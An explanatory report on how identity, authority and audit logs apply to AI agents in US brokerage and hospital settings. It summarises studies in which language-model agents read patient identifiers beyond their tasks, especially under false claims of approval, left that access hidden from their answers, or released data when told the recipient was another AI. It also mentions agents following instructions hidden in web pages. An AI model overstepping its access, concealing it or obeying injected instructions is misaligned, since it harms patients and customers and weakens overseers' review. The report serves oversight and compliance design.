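| US order memorandum | The broker responsible for the account | The same broker, and the employee if that is someone else |
| CME order | Marked automated, with the ID of the person or team monitoring | Marked manual, with the employee's ID |
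| EU transaction report | The algorithm's designation | The employee, if the employee made the decision |

An agent that only recommends may therefore not appear in any of the three, even if the employee accepts its advice 99 times in 100. When a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the European regulation requires the firm to decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. The article on investment decisions has a similar rule for decisions made by several people, but none for those made by a person and an algorithm together, which is how many firms will first use agents.

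### Is an agent a "user" of patient data?

HIPAA's Security Rule, unlike Rule 17a-3, mentions software. Section 164.312(a)(1), in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires a hospital to limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, so the hospital's agent may have access in its own right. But the same section requires a unique name or number for tracking "user identity" without mentioning software. Whether each agent needs its own identifier depends on whether it is a user, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines as "a person or entity with authorized access". FindLaw's *§ 45.164.304 Definitions* had the same wording in January 2025.

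The argument for treating an agent as a user starts with the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which defines access as the ability or means to read, write, modify or communicate data, or to use any system resource. An agent with a login to the chart system has that ability, and the hospital has authorised it. Because this is a security rule, it also matters that computer security specialists commonly use "entity" for anything that can have an identity in a system, including a device or a running program. The purpose of the requirement supports the same reading, since a hospital that can't tell its agents apart can't examine what any one of them did.

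The argument against counting software as a "user" relies on the rule's wording. HHS wrote "software programs" where it meant software and put "processes" beside persons in the definition of confidentiality, but it used neither term in the definition of user. HIPAA's general definitions describe a person as a human being, a corporation or some "other entity, public or private", which suggests that an entity is an organisation. HHS also wrote much of the rest of the Security Rule on the assumption that those with access are people, whom the hospital trains and can punish.

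The drafting argument seems slightly stronger legally, but it has awkward consequences. If a program is never a user, then the user behind the agent's access must be someone else. When a nurse asks the agent for a form, the user is the nurse. When the agent works through a queue overnight, the user could be the hospital or the vendor that runs the agent, since both are entities. A single login for everything a vendor's software does would then identify the user uniquely but give an investigator almost no useful information. A hospital that gives each agent its own identifier, and also logs the person who made the request, complies on either reading.

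In January 2025, HHS proposed to settle the matter by requiring a unique identifier for each user and each "technology asset", a term that covers software. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software, notes in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that HHS has removed the final rule from its current agenda. The association puts the delay at July 2027 or later.

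Section 164.312(d) also requires the hospital to have authentication procedures to verify that a person or entity seeking access to ePHI is the one claimed, although the definition of authentication mentions only a person. People prove who they are with a password, a badge or a fingerprint. A program usually presents a secret key, and the check establishes only that the sender holds that key. If three agents hold it, the check succeeds for all three. It also succeeds for an agent following instructions from a malicious document it has just read, because the agent's identity has not changed.

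### Shared, borrowed and inherited logins

Suppose the hospital runs three agents, one that drafts requests to insurers, one that assigns billing codes and one that books appointments, and all of them use a service account called svc-ai-01. The log shows that svc-ai-01 opened a patient's psychiatric notes on Tuesday. The billing agent might have needed them and the booking agent should not have, but the log doesn't show which agent opened them. A reviewer would have to search all three agents' traces for a matching request.

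Such a search depends on accurate clocks. Suppose ten trading agents share a login and together send five orders a second. If the order system's clock and the harness's clock may each be off by 50 milliseconds, they can differ by up to a tenth of a second in either direction. An entry in the order log could then match any order in a 0.2-second window, which contains one order on average. If the harness's clock may be off by a full second, the window grows to 2.1 seconds and contains about ten. The share name and quantity will narrow the list, but less so when all ten agents respond to the same news by ordering the same shares. Separate logins avoid the problem with little effort. The CME system would not require them if one person monitored all ten agents. The European system would require separate designations if the agents ran different code or strategies.

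A borrowed login is worse, because the log looks complete. If a nurse gives the hospital's agent her password, or lets it work in a browser where she has already signed in, the chart system records her name for every note the agent opens. Her name correctly identifies the principal but not the actor, because the agent chooses which notes to open. If she picked the chart and the agent only copied text from it, the agent would be little more than a browser or keyboard shortcut, which nobody expects a hospital to log.

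CME forbids anyone to enter an order in its markets under another person's ID. HIPAA has no rule that explicit, but an identifier that two actors use is no longer unique, and a system that mistakes the agent for the nurse has not verified who is seeking access. If the agent opens a local celebrity's chart, the hospital will question the nurse, and she may have no way to show that she didn't do it. A nurse who did open the chart could also blame the agent.

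Agents also start other agents. The agent that drafts insurance requests might hand the cardiology notes to a sub-agent, which reads them, returns a summary and stops after 40 seconds. If the sub-agent inherits its parent's login, its reading appears in the log as the parent's. That is tolerable if both belong to one program and the trace shows the handover, but much less so if the sub-agent runs at another company. If each sub-agent gets a new identifier, the log shows exactly which one acted, but it soon fills with identifiers for sub-agents that no longer exist. Those identifiers are useful only if the hospital also keeps a register of which agent started each sub-agent, for which task and with which model version.

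The securities rules require such a register only for people. Rule 17a-3 requires a list of their internal codes but no equivalent for programs. Under the same rule, the term "instruction" must include instructions "between partners and employees". An agent is neither, so when a parent agent tells a sub-agent to buy shares, the firm clearly must record the resulting order, but it is doubtful whether it must record the instruction.

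### A credential with two names

Delegated credentials, the usual technical solution to borrowed logins, let a program act for a person without logging in as that person. OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password, has had an extension for this since 2020.

1. The nurse signs in to the hospital's identity server, which issues a token with her as its subject. A token is a short text that the server signs, so that other systems can check that it is genuine.
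2. The agent proves its own identity to the same server with a key that no other program holds.
3. The agent presents the nurse's token and asks for a new one that is good for the chart system.
4. The server checks whether this agent may act for this nurse. If so, it issues a token with the nurse as subject and the agent as actor. The token also states what the agent may do, such as read notes, and when it expires, perhaps in five minutes.
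5. The agent sends this token with its request. The chart system checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, opens the chart and writes both names in its log.

A sub-agent can repeat the exchange. Its token then lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the parent agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, the chart system must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, so the earlier actors only provide information for the log.

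The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token names the nurse but no actor. The chart system then can't distinguish the agent from the nurse, so a hospital can install the new technology and still have a log that names only her. Even a token that names the agent shows only that the server let it act for the nurse, not that she wanted this particular chart opened. A record of who carried out an action, such as a trade, doesn't establish whether a person approved it.

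The chart system also needs a place to record both names. FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health data between systems, has a record format for this called AuditEvent. Each AuditEvent lists the data involved and one or more participants, which the standard confusingly calls "agents" whether they are people, organisations or software. A flag marks the participant that initiated the event, and only one participant can have it. For the chart request, the nurse would be listed with the flag and the software without it, and a parent agent could be listed as a further participant. The Security Rule doesn't require hospitals to use FHIR for their access logs, and a system that supports AuditEvent may still record only one participant.

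In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. The centre asked for comments on the paper, which is a plan for a possible project and doesn't bind hospitals or broker-dealers.

Here is an invented log line for the hospital's agent with a shared service account:

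```
2026-12-02T14:07:31Z login=svc-ai-01 action=read patient=48213 result=ok
```

With a delegated credential and a login for each agent, the same event could look like this:

```
2026-12-02T14:07:31.482Z requester=nurse:r.ortiz actor=agent:insurer-forms
  version=3.2 run=7f19 parent=none login=svc-insurer-forms
  action=read patient=48213 item=cardiology-note result=ok
```

The run number identifies the trace, and the version identifies the model, instructions and tools in use that day. For a queue that runs overnight, the requester would be the hospital department that scheduled the work, because naming a nurse who was asleep would record the action under someone who didn't take it, as a borrowed login does.

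Even the longer log entry doesn't name the person responsible for the agent. The nurse asked for the form, but she may have no say over how the agent is built or when someone switches it off. The responsible person changes with shifts, holidays and resignations, so their name fits better in a dated register than in each log entry. CME's five-year history of who was behind each operator ID is a working example, though a hospital that copied it would need to keep the agent's name as well as the name of the person watching it.

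## Who authorised the transaction

A log can record the agent, its login and the person behind it without showing whether anyone allowed the purchase. Authority is the right to take a particular action on someone else's behalf, and it has to come from a person or body entitled to give it. The authority to buy the 1,000 shares comes from the customer, who owns the money, and passes through the firm.

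Authority differs from identity, which is who acted, and from permission, which is what a system lets a login do. Suppose an agent's service account can order any listed share for any of the firm's customers, but one customer agreed only to large US companies. If the agent buys that customer shares in a small mining company, the log identifies the agent correctly and the order system accepts the order, yet nobody entitled to approve the purchase did so. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) makes the same distinction. Access controls decide whether an identity may use a resource, but an agent with access can still propose an amount or recipient outside its mandate, the written terms of its delegated power.

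Ruppert warns that agents may go beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and the actual scope can differ from the intended one. If a customer asks for "safe companies", the agent might buy a heavily indebted electricity supplier because people often call utilities safe. The purchase fits the request but may not be what the customer meant, and a human broker would probably have asked. Limits written as numbers and lists are less ambiguous, though they can't capture everything a customer has in mind.

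### Discretion under Rule 3260

A broker with discretion decides what to trade without asking the customer first. A broker who also earns commission on each trade has a reason to trade too much, so FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* sets conditions. The customer must first give written authorisation to "a stated individual or individuals", and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the accounts often for trading that is excessive given the customer's finances. Under an SEC rule, eCFR's *§ 240.15c1-7 Discretionary accounts*, such excessive trading counts as fraud.

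Rule 3260 doesn't define discretion, but one of its exceptions shows where the line falls. If the customer orders a definite amount of a specified security, the broker may choose the time and price without written authorisation. That freedom normally ends with the business day, and the order ticket has to show that the broker used it. Applied to an agent, the rule gives these results:

| The customer's instruction | What the agent chooses | Treatment under Rule 3260 |
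|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares of this company now | Nothing | No discretion |
| Buy 1,000 shares of this company today at a good price | Time and price | Exempt, but the ticket must show it |
| Buy 1,000 shares of this company some time this month | Time and price, over weeks | Exempt only if the customer signed and dated a written extension |
| Put $50,000 into a bank | The company | Discretion |
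| Keep my portfolio within these limits | Company, amount, time and price | Discretion |

Rule 17a-3 requires the firm to mark the order memorandum if the firm or an associated person entered the order under discretionary authority, according to eCFR. *Are you Retaining Correct Order Memorandum?* (RIA Compliance Consultants, 2007) reproduces rule text that requires investment advisers to mark such orders too. The mark doesn't show what limits the customer had set.

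### Whose discretion is it?

The "stated individual" is almost certainly a human being. Under FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* (2024), the firm must keep the dated signature of each named associated person who has discretion over an account, and software can't sign in that sense. California's version, *Discretionary Authority* in the California Code of Regulations, limits the choice to an individual who is a broker-dealer or one of its sales agents. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015) proposed replacing "stated individual" with "named associated person", after an earlier draft had used "named natural person". FINRA put neither phrase into the current rule, but that is a weak basis for arguing that "stated individual" is loose enough to let a firm name a program on the form.

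The firm therefore has to name a broker, and can argue that she exercises the discretion and uses the agent as a tool. Brokers have long used stock screens and pricing models, and Rule 3260 doesn't regulate how they reach their decisions. The argument is good if she chose the strategy, set the limits and monitors the trades. It is much weaker if the agent picked one company out of thousands overnight and she learned of it from a report the next morning. The customer agreed to rely on her judgement, and under general agency law a person entrusted with discretion normally can't hand it to someone else without consent.

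Rule 17a-3 recognises that a firm itself can exercise discretion, so the firm can correctly mark an agent's order as discretionary even if the authorisation it holds names a broker who made no decision about the order.

Authorisation is easier to establish for a conventional program than for an agent. If a customer agrees that a program should restore a 60/40 split between a share fund and a bond fund every quarter, the customer has in effect approved each trade by approving the formula. With an agent, the customer approves only the limits, and the agent later chooses the trades within them. The wider the limits, the weaker the customer's signature is as evidence that they approved any one purchase.

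A firm could deal with most of this by stating in the authorisation that the named broker may use software to choose investments, and by listing the limits on that software. The 2015 proposal, which FINRA did not adopt, would have confined discretion to the terms in the customer's written authorisation. It is still a sensible model for a customer agreement that covers an agent.

### Limits that stop an order before it reaches the market

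The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, which dates from November 2010, applies to broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give customers such access. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that these firms' controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be erroneous. The firm must also block orders in securities that it or the customer may not trade, and restrict its trading systems to "authorized persons". "Authorized" means allowed to use the system, which is permission in the sense used here.

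An order can pass all of these checks without the customer's authority. Suppose the customer's account is worth $600,000 and the mandate allows no more than 10 percent in one company. The account already holds 500 shares of a company trading at $48, and the agent buys 1,000 more. The order costs $48,000, far below the firm's credit threshold. The price is normal, the share is not on a restricted list, and the login is valid. But the account now holds $72,000 of the company, which is 12 percent of its value and more than the customer authorised.

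The Market Access Rule leaves this gap because its financial controls are meant, according to SEC staff, to limit the broker-dealer's own exposure. The rule also requires firms to block orders that fail regulatory requirements which apply before order entry, and one could argue that Rule 3260's prior authorisation is such a requirement. At most, that would stop discretionary orders for an account with no authorisation on file. It would not make the firm check each order against the customer's 10 percent limit.

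The controls also depend on who sets them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examiners' findings, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, could not document why the thresholds were reasonable, or lacked adequate procedures for changing them during the day. The last fault is more serious with an agent, because a limit doesn't restrain an agent whose login can raise it. Properly set controls are still useful against an agent that gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending the same order.

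### The customer's own agent

Sometimes the customer supplies the agent. In May 2026, the online broker Robinhood let technically skilled customers connect their own agents. In late September it began offering ready-made agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can tell the agent to buy $200 of Ford stock or to look for opportunities overnight. The agent trades in a separate account, and the customer can cap the size of its trades and require it to ask before each one. Over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

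Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". It also warns that an agent may trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. If Robinhood is right, the order is the customer's. The memorandum shows that the customer entered it electronically and has no discretionary mark, because neither the firm nor an associated person chose the shares. Rule 3260 doesn't apply either, since it restricts only the firm and its representatives. The required record is then the same as if the customer had tapped "buy" on a phone.

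According to Roberts, Robinhood compares its agents' suggestions and actions to the customer asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is fair for an agent that the customer built or bought elsewhere. Robinhood disclaims any control, supervision or audit of such third-party agents in *Put institutional power to work*. The comparison is harder to apply to agents that Robinhood hosts, with models that it selected and connected to its own order system. If a regulator decided that the firm was choosing the shares, the orders would need the discretionary mark, and the customer's written authorisation would have to name the individual exercising discretion, but no individual would be doing so. In Robinhood's favour, the customer still picks the model, writes the instructions and sets the limits. Roberts considers it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong.

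FINRA's 2015 proposal would have covered orders from anyone other than the customer. The firm would have needed the customer's signed and dated authorisation, and each order would have had to fall within it. The proposal would have exempted online accounts where the firm neither knew nor had reason to know that someone else was placing the order. A firm could have relied on that exemption if a customer gave an agent a password, but not if the firm had opened a special account for agents. However, the proposal referred to a "person", so it might not have covered software.

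A separate account is still useful evidence that the customer let an agent trade with a certain amount of money, and its settings show on what terms. Some contracts replace such evidence with a presumption. Robinhood's agreement for its European crypto service lets it treat every order placed through an account as placed or authorised by the customer, without checking. Such a clause settles who bears the loss, but it doesn't show that the customer wanted the trade.

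In June 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC whether using a third-party agent changes a broker-dealer's obligations, including those on books and records, and when an agent or its developer would have to register. They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

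### Signed payment mandates

Designers of payment systems have tried to attach the customer's approval to the transaction itself. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases that agents make on people's behalf. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, describes how AP2 turns an approval into a mandate, a short text that states the terms of the transaction. Like the tokens used for delegated credentials, a mandate carries an expiry time and a signature made with a secret key, and the recipient checks both. A mandate is better evidence of approval than a login because it is tied to particular terms.

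Lan and colleagues found that these checks don't account for how agents behave in practice. An agent that gets no reply often tries again, and the protocol doesn't require the recipient to accept a mandate only once, so the customer may pay twice. Someone could also take a mandate meant for one merchant and present it to another that uses the same payment processor. Valid mandates may end up in system logs, where anyone with access can copy and use them. A firm that saves complete agent traces as evidence of approval may therefore also be saving approvals that still work, and it would need to mask them or let them expire quickly.

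In the team's simulation, a program that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. A program that also tied each mandate to its merchant and task, and accepted it only once, stopped them all. Because the team designed both the attacks and the defence, the simulation shows that the mechanism works but not how often such misuse happens.

Accepting each token only once does not by itself prevent duplicate transactions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has one approval to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost and the agent asks again. The system issues a new single-use token for the same approval, and the customer loses $1,000. The remedy is a lasting record of the approval and of how many transactions it allows. Without that record, a customer who approved the purchase of 1,000 shares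 could end up with 2,000, with a valid token for each purchase.

Even a mandate without these faults shows only what the key holder signed. Gong and colleagues examined 1,193 payments on a public blockchain that fitted the pattern of a signed transfer. An outsider could verify the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount and the period of validity. But the blockchain didn't show whether anyone in an organisation had approved the payment, or whether the goods had arrived.

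### Separating the proposal from the decision

In the design that Gong and colleagues call Authority–Inference Separation, the model proposes transactions but can't carry them out. For the brokerage agent, it would work like this:

1. The firm registers the agent with an identifier, a purpose and a named human owner. It writes the customer's mandate in a form that software can check, with limits and an expiry date.
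2. The model fills in a typed intent, a form with fixed fields for the account, the action, the company, the number of shares and the trading venue. It may attach its reasons, but they have no influence on the decision.
3. A separate rule engine, which is ordinary deterministic code, compares the intent with the mandate, the current policy, the account's holdings and any approvals required. If something it needs is missing, it refuses or passes the case to a person.
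4. The engine refuses the intent or issues a token for it. Either way, it logs the decision with a reason code, such as "holding above 10 percent".
5. The engine ties the token to a hash of the intent, a short string calculated from all its fields. Changing 1,000 shares to 1,100 changes the hash, and the token no longer fits.
6. The program that connects to the market checks the token, sends the order and marks the token as used.

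The condition in the last step is:

Execute(I, t) = 1 if and only if Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and Unused(n) = 1

Here, I is the intent, t is the current time, and τ is the token. Verify checks the token's signature, and Bind checks that the token matches the hash h(I). The token expires at t_exp, and n is a number that the system accepts only once.

The reason code is a more dependable explanation than the agent's stated reasoning, because the same rules that produced it allowed or blocked the order. It explains why the order could go ahead, but not why the model tried to buy the shares.

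Gong and colleagues tested the design with 48 invented cases, 12 in each of four areas (treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations). Of these, 36 were attempts at unauthorised transactions, such as an excessive amount, an expired mandate, a switched recipient or a reused token. Eight were valid, and in the remaining four the transaction went through but the service it paid for never arrived. They compared three systems:

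| System | Unauthorised attempts accepted | Valid cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with direct access | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt-based policy, checked in the agent's own software | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Authority–Inference Separation | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The middle system accepted 20 attempts because the researchers built it with no defence against five of the attack types. It checked amounts, permitted assets, expiry dates and approvals, so it stopped all 16 attempts of those four types. No live language model took part, so the test does not estimate how often a real agent would try something unauthorised or how often a real prompt would stop it. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences, and they left out stolen keys, a compromised rule engine and simultaneous requests. Eight valid cases are too few to show that the engine would rarely block a legitimate order.

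The test does show that a check made before an order goes out can fail if nothing checks the order again. The middle system approved a transaction, then accepted a change to the recipient and sent the changed version. The token prevents this kind of failure.

The design is only as reliable as the mandate and data it uses. If the engine reads yesterday's holdings, it may miss the 500 shares the account bought this morning and let the holding reach 12 percent. It also can't turn a question of judgement into a rule. Gong and colleagues leave the question of whether an investment is suitable to separate monitoring, and note that enforcing a policy consistently doesn't make the policy legitimate.

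FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests denying agents access to trading, payment or account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Under Authority–Inference Separation, the model has no such access, but its proposals still lead to trades without a person in between. FINRA's suggestion is not a rule, and a firm that adopted Authority–Inference Separation would still have to justify it to examiners.

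### What would prove authority for the 1,000 shares

Suppose the customer later complains about the purchase. To show that it had authority, the firm would need:

- the customer's written authorisation, signed before the trade, which names a broker and allows that broker to use software to choose shares
- the firm's written acceptance of the account and the broker's dated signature
- the mandate in force at that minute, including the 10 percent limit
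- a record that the broker assigned this version of the agent to this account
- the agent's proposal and the result of the check, with the holdings and price that the check used
- proof that the order sent to the market matched the proposal and went out only once
- the order memorandum with its discretionary mark, and the firm's prompt written approval

The securities rules clearly require the first two items and the last, though the authorisation doesn't have to mention software. They don't expressly require the firm to record which agent the broker assigned or the result of a check against the customer's own limits. Without those two records, the firm could show that the customer trusted a broker and that an order went out, but nothing that happened in between. If the customer had instead ordered 1,000 shares of that company, records of the instruction and the matching order would be enough.

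A complete file can still leave it unclear who authorised a trade. Suppose the order would have brought the account to only 8 percent, so that it passed every check, and the agent bought because of an altered headline. A broker who believes false news still acts within her authority, and the customer's complaint would be about carelessness. If the agent had instead obeyed an instruction to buy the shares hidden in the web page, the choice would have come from a stranger whom the customer never authorised. The intent, the token and the reason code would be identical in both cases, and the firm could tell them apart only from the copy of the page in the agent trace.

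## Whether access to a patient's record was proper

A broker-dealer can check an order against the customer's mandate before sending it, but patients don't sign an authorization each time someone opens their record. A nurse who had to ask permission first would sometimes see the record too late. Hospitals therefore give staff broad access in advance and later look for records opened without good reason. The access log is useful for this only if a reviewer can tell which accesses were proper.

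### What the hospital has to log, review and keep

The Security Rule's audit controls standard, section 164.312(b) in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires the hospital to record and examine activity. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), also in eCFR, requires it to regularly review records of that activity, such as audit logs, access reports and security incident tracking reports.

D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, a compliance summary, notes that the rule doesn't specify which events to log or what to retain. A hospital could log every document that someone opens, or only every chart. If it logs only charts, it can still ask a nurse which documents she read. But if an agent opens 40 documents in one chart, the log would show only that the agent opened the chart.

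How long the hospital must keep the log is disputed. Section 164.316(b) sets a six-year period for the hospital's written policies and for a record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires it to document. This period arguably covers raw logs, because the hospital must record activity and a log is a record of activity. The objection is that the audit controls standard doesn't use the word "document", which the rule uses elsewhere, for example for security incidents and their outcomes. On that reading, the hospital must keep evidence that it reviewed the log but may delete the entries.

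The narrower reading fits the words a little better, but relying on it is risky. HHS can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation, and a hospital without its logs may be unable to show that nothing improper happened. Storage is also a weak reason not to keep the logs. At 500 bytes an entry, an agent that makes 32,000 entries a night would fill about 35 gigabytes in six years. The agent trace is a harder case because it holds copies of the documents.

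### How much of the chart is necessary

Whether a particular opening of a patient's record was justified depends on HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs who may use patient information and for what, rather than on the Security Rule. Under section 164.502(b), in eCFR's *Security and Privacy*, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Under section 164.514(d), the hospital identifies which classes of workers need patient information and which categories each class needs, then makes reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. It may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

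The treatment exception to this standard covers only disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment and requests by one. A cardiologist who asks another hospital for a patient's file may receive all of it. The exception doesn't cover use inside the hospital, so role-based limits still apply to the hospital's own staff, although the hospital can decide that its doctors and nurses need whole charts.

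When the hospital's agent requests an insurer's advance approval, the Privacy Rule classes the purpose as payment, so the minimum necessary standard applies in full. If the same agent summarised the same chart for a cardiologist before an appointment, the log entries could be identical, but the purpose would be treatment and the hospital could justify letting it read much more.

Suppose an agent opens all 40 documents in a chart to find the six that support a request. Opening everything by default seems hard to defend as a reasonable effort to limit access, because chart systems list documents by type, date and department, and the agent could read the list and open perhaps ten. A clerk would leaf through the chart too, since nobody can know which notes matter without looking. But when the agent opens a document, the full text goes into the trace and, if another company hosts the model, to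 that company as well.

### Inside the hospital and outside it

HIPAA distinguishes use from disclosure. In HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2013), use includes the "examination, or analysis" of patient information within the organisation that holds it. Disclosure is its release outside that organisation, including the "provision of access" to it. If the hospital runs the agent's model on its own machines, the agent's reading of a patient's chart is a use. If a vendor runs the agent, the hospital discloses the chart to the vendor, and the vendor then uses it.

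The hospital may give a vendor access to patient data under a contract that limits what the vendor can do with it. The Security Rule also directly requires the vendor to log activity and review it. If the vendor sends the text to another company's language model, that company is ordinarily a business associate too and needs a contract with the vendor. The evidence is then spread across several companies. The hospital's log shows that the vendor's login opened a cardiology note, while the vendor's trace shows which agent asked for the note and what it did next. The model company may have kept a copy of the text or nothing.

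Patients can learn about some disclosures by asking for an accounting, which lists the date, recipient, purpose and a brief description of the information for each disclosure in the previous six years. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, which are most of them. In commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS refused to drop this exception because it thought tracking every such disclosure would burden hospitals and make the lists too long to be of much value.

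For the hospital's agent, the results are as follows:

| What happens | How HIPAA classes it | In the patient's accounting? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own model reads the chart | Use | No |
| A vendor's agent reads the chart under contract | Disclosure to a business associate, for payment | No |
| The hospital sends the form to the patient's insurer | Disclosure for payment | No |
| The agent sends the form to the wrong insurer | Disclosure without permission | Yes |
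| The agent types the patient's name and diagnosis into a public search engine | Disclosure without permission | Yes |

A patient who thinks a neighbour on the hospital's staff has read their chart learns nothing from the accounting, because it lists only disclosures and the neighbour's reading was a use. The patient has to complain and rely on the hospital to check its log. The hospital has a similar problem with its vendor. Its contract must require the vendor to supply information for accountings, but that information need not include what the agent read for payment purposes. The vendor must also report any use outside the contract that it becomes aware of, but it may not notice one unless it checks. A hospital that wants the agent's traces should require them in the contract.

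### How hospitals find snooping

Few hospitals could read their logs line by line, so software compares the entries with other data and flags suspicious ones. The usual tests look for what curious or dishonest employees do:

| Test | What it catches in people | What happens with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same surname or address as the patient | Looking up relatives, former partners and neighbours | A service account has no surname or address, so the test never fires |
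| No care relationship, such as an appointment or a stay on the employee's ward | Looking up celebrities and colleagues | The agent is on no care team, so the test fires for every patient |
| Unusual volume | Collecting data to sell | The test fires on every shift |
| Unusual hour or place | Someone else using a stolen password | The agent works overnight from a server |
| A pop-up that demands a reason | Idle curiosity, because people think twice | The model writes a plausible reason each time |

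People open charts improperly because they know the patient, have heard of the patient or can profit from the data, and they can read only a limited number in a shift. An agent has no personal ties to patients and doesn't get bored. It is more likely to open the wrong chart because two patients have the same name, its request to the chart system was too broad, or somebody told it to. Comparing the employee with the patient doesn't detect any of these cases.

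People can also use an agent to snoop. If a nurse has it prepare a form for her former husband, the surname test still works, but only if the log records her name as well as the agent's.

The care relationship test already fails for billing clerks, who open charts all day without treating patients. A hospital can instead check whether the patient has an open bill, and a similar check would suit an agent.

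### Thirty-two thousand entries a night

The following numbers are invented. The hospital's agent opens 40 documents for each of 800 patients a night, which adds 32,000 entries to the log under one name. A billing clerk opens about 400 documents in a shift, so the hospital has set its volume alarm at 1,000. Over an eight-hour night the agent opens 4,000 documents an hour and sets off the alarm after fifteen minutes. Because the alarm goes off every night, the privacy office soon stops investigating it.

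The hospital could give the agent its own threshold. If the queue varies between 700 and 900 patients, a normal night has between 28,000 and 36,000 entries, so the threshold has to be above 36,000 to avoid false alarms. On a night with 700 patients, the agent could then read 200 extra charts in full without triggering the alarm. A clerk who did that would probably lose her job. A threshold that high might catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it would miss ordinary misuse.

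Better software compares each login's activity with its own history instead of a fixed number. It would detect an agent that suddenly read twice as much as usual, but not one that had read too much since its first night, because the excess would be its normal pattern.

Checking by hand is no better. At five seconds an entry, one night's log would take a reviewer about 44 hours to read.

### How much agents read beyond the task

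Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials on five language models with 100 synthetic patients. Each model had one tool for clinical information, one for laboratory results and one for identifiers, such as name, address and social security number. Four of the nine tasks, such as confirming a date of birth, needed identifiers, while the rest, such as adjusting a diabetes medicine, did not. The identifiers were invented values that the researchers could search for in each final answer. The researchers varied the standing instructions, from none about privacy to a strict hospital policy. They also varied the wording of the request, from plain to a pushy version that claimed without evidence that someone had approved all use of the tools.

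Three models looked up identifiers on tasks that didn't need them: DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4 percent of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8 percent and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5 percent. These averages exclude a fourth set of instructions, which urged the models to use every tool, but pushy requests still count for far more in them than they would in a hospital. The three models' rates were between 0.3 and 1.3 percent with a plain request and between 43 and 76 percent with the false claim of approval. GPT-5.5 made unneeded lookups in about half a percent of trials without a privacy instruction and in none with one. Claude Opus 4.8 made none.

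The plain-request rates may be too low for real hospitals, because in every trial the identifier tool's description included a warning that the tool was restricted. The tasks also differ, since the hospital agent needs the patient's name and member number for an insurer's form. Any information it opens unnecessarily is more likely to be clinical, such as psychiatric notes opened for a heart scan. But if the agent opened information it didn't need for 0.3 to 1.3 percent of its 800 patients a night, that would be between two and ten people. If there were five, a reviewer who checked 20 of the 800 at random would have about a 12 percent chance of finding any.

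Under the strictest policy, between 48 and 93 percent of the unneeded lookups by the three models left no identifier in the final answer, so a nurse reading the finished form wouldn't find them. Lee and colleagues call this silent access. It does appear in a log of what the agent opened. The extra data did not make the answers measurably more complete overall.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes a similar case with clinical data. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent on a simulated hospital system had to report two laboratory values. It could have requested only those two fields, but it requested every field. The record it received included the patient's national identity number and home address. The agent's answer contained only the two values, but the agent revealed the identity number when the researchers asked a follow-up question. The paper presents this as a single case, so it shows how an agent can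 read more than it needs but not how often this happens.

Agents can also pass on more than they should, which becomes a disclosure when the recipient is outside the hospital. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that agents' requests to other systems contained an average of 5.88 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Health information appeared even in requests about travel and finance. In one example in *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model refused to release any of nine fields from a patient's record, then released all nine when its instructions described the recipient as another AI agent, although the request, data and privacy policy were the same. A hospital whose agent hands work to a vendor's agent would want to test for this.

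Stricter instructions can make an agent skip lookups it needs. When told to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4 percent of the lookups its tasks required. In a hospital, that could leave a form incomplete and delay treatment.

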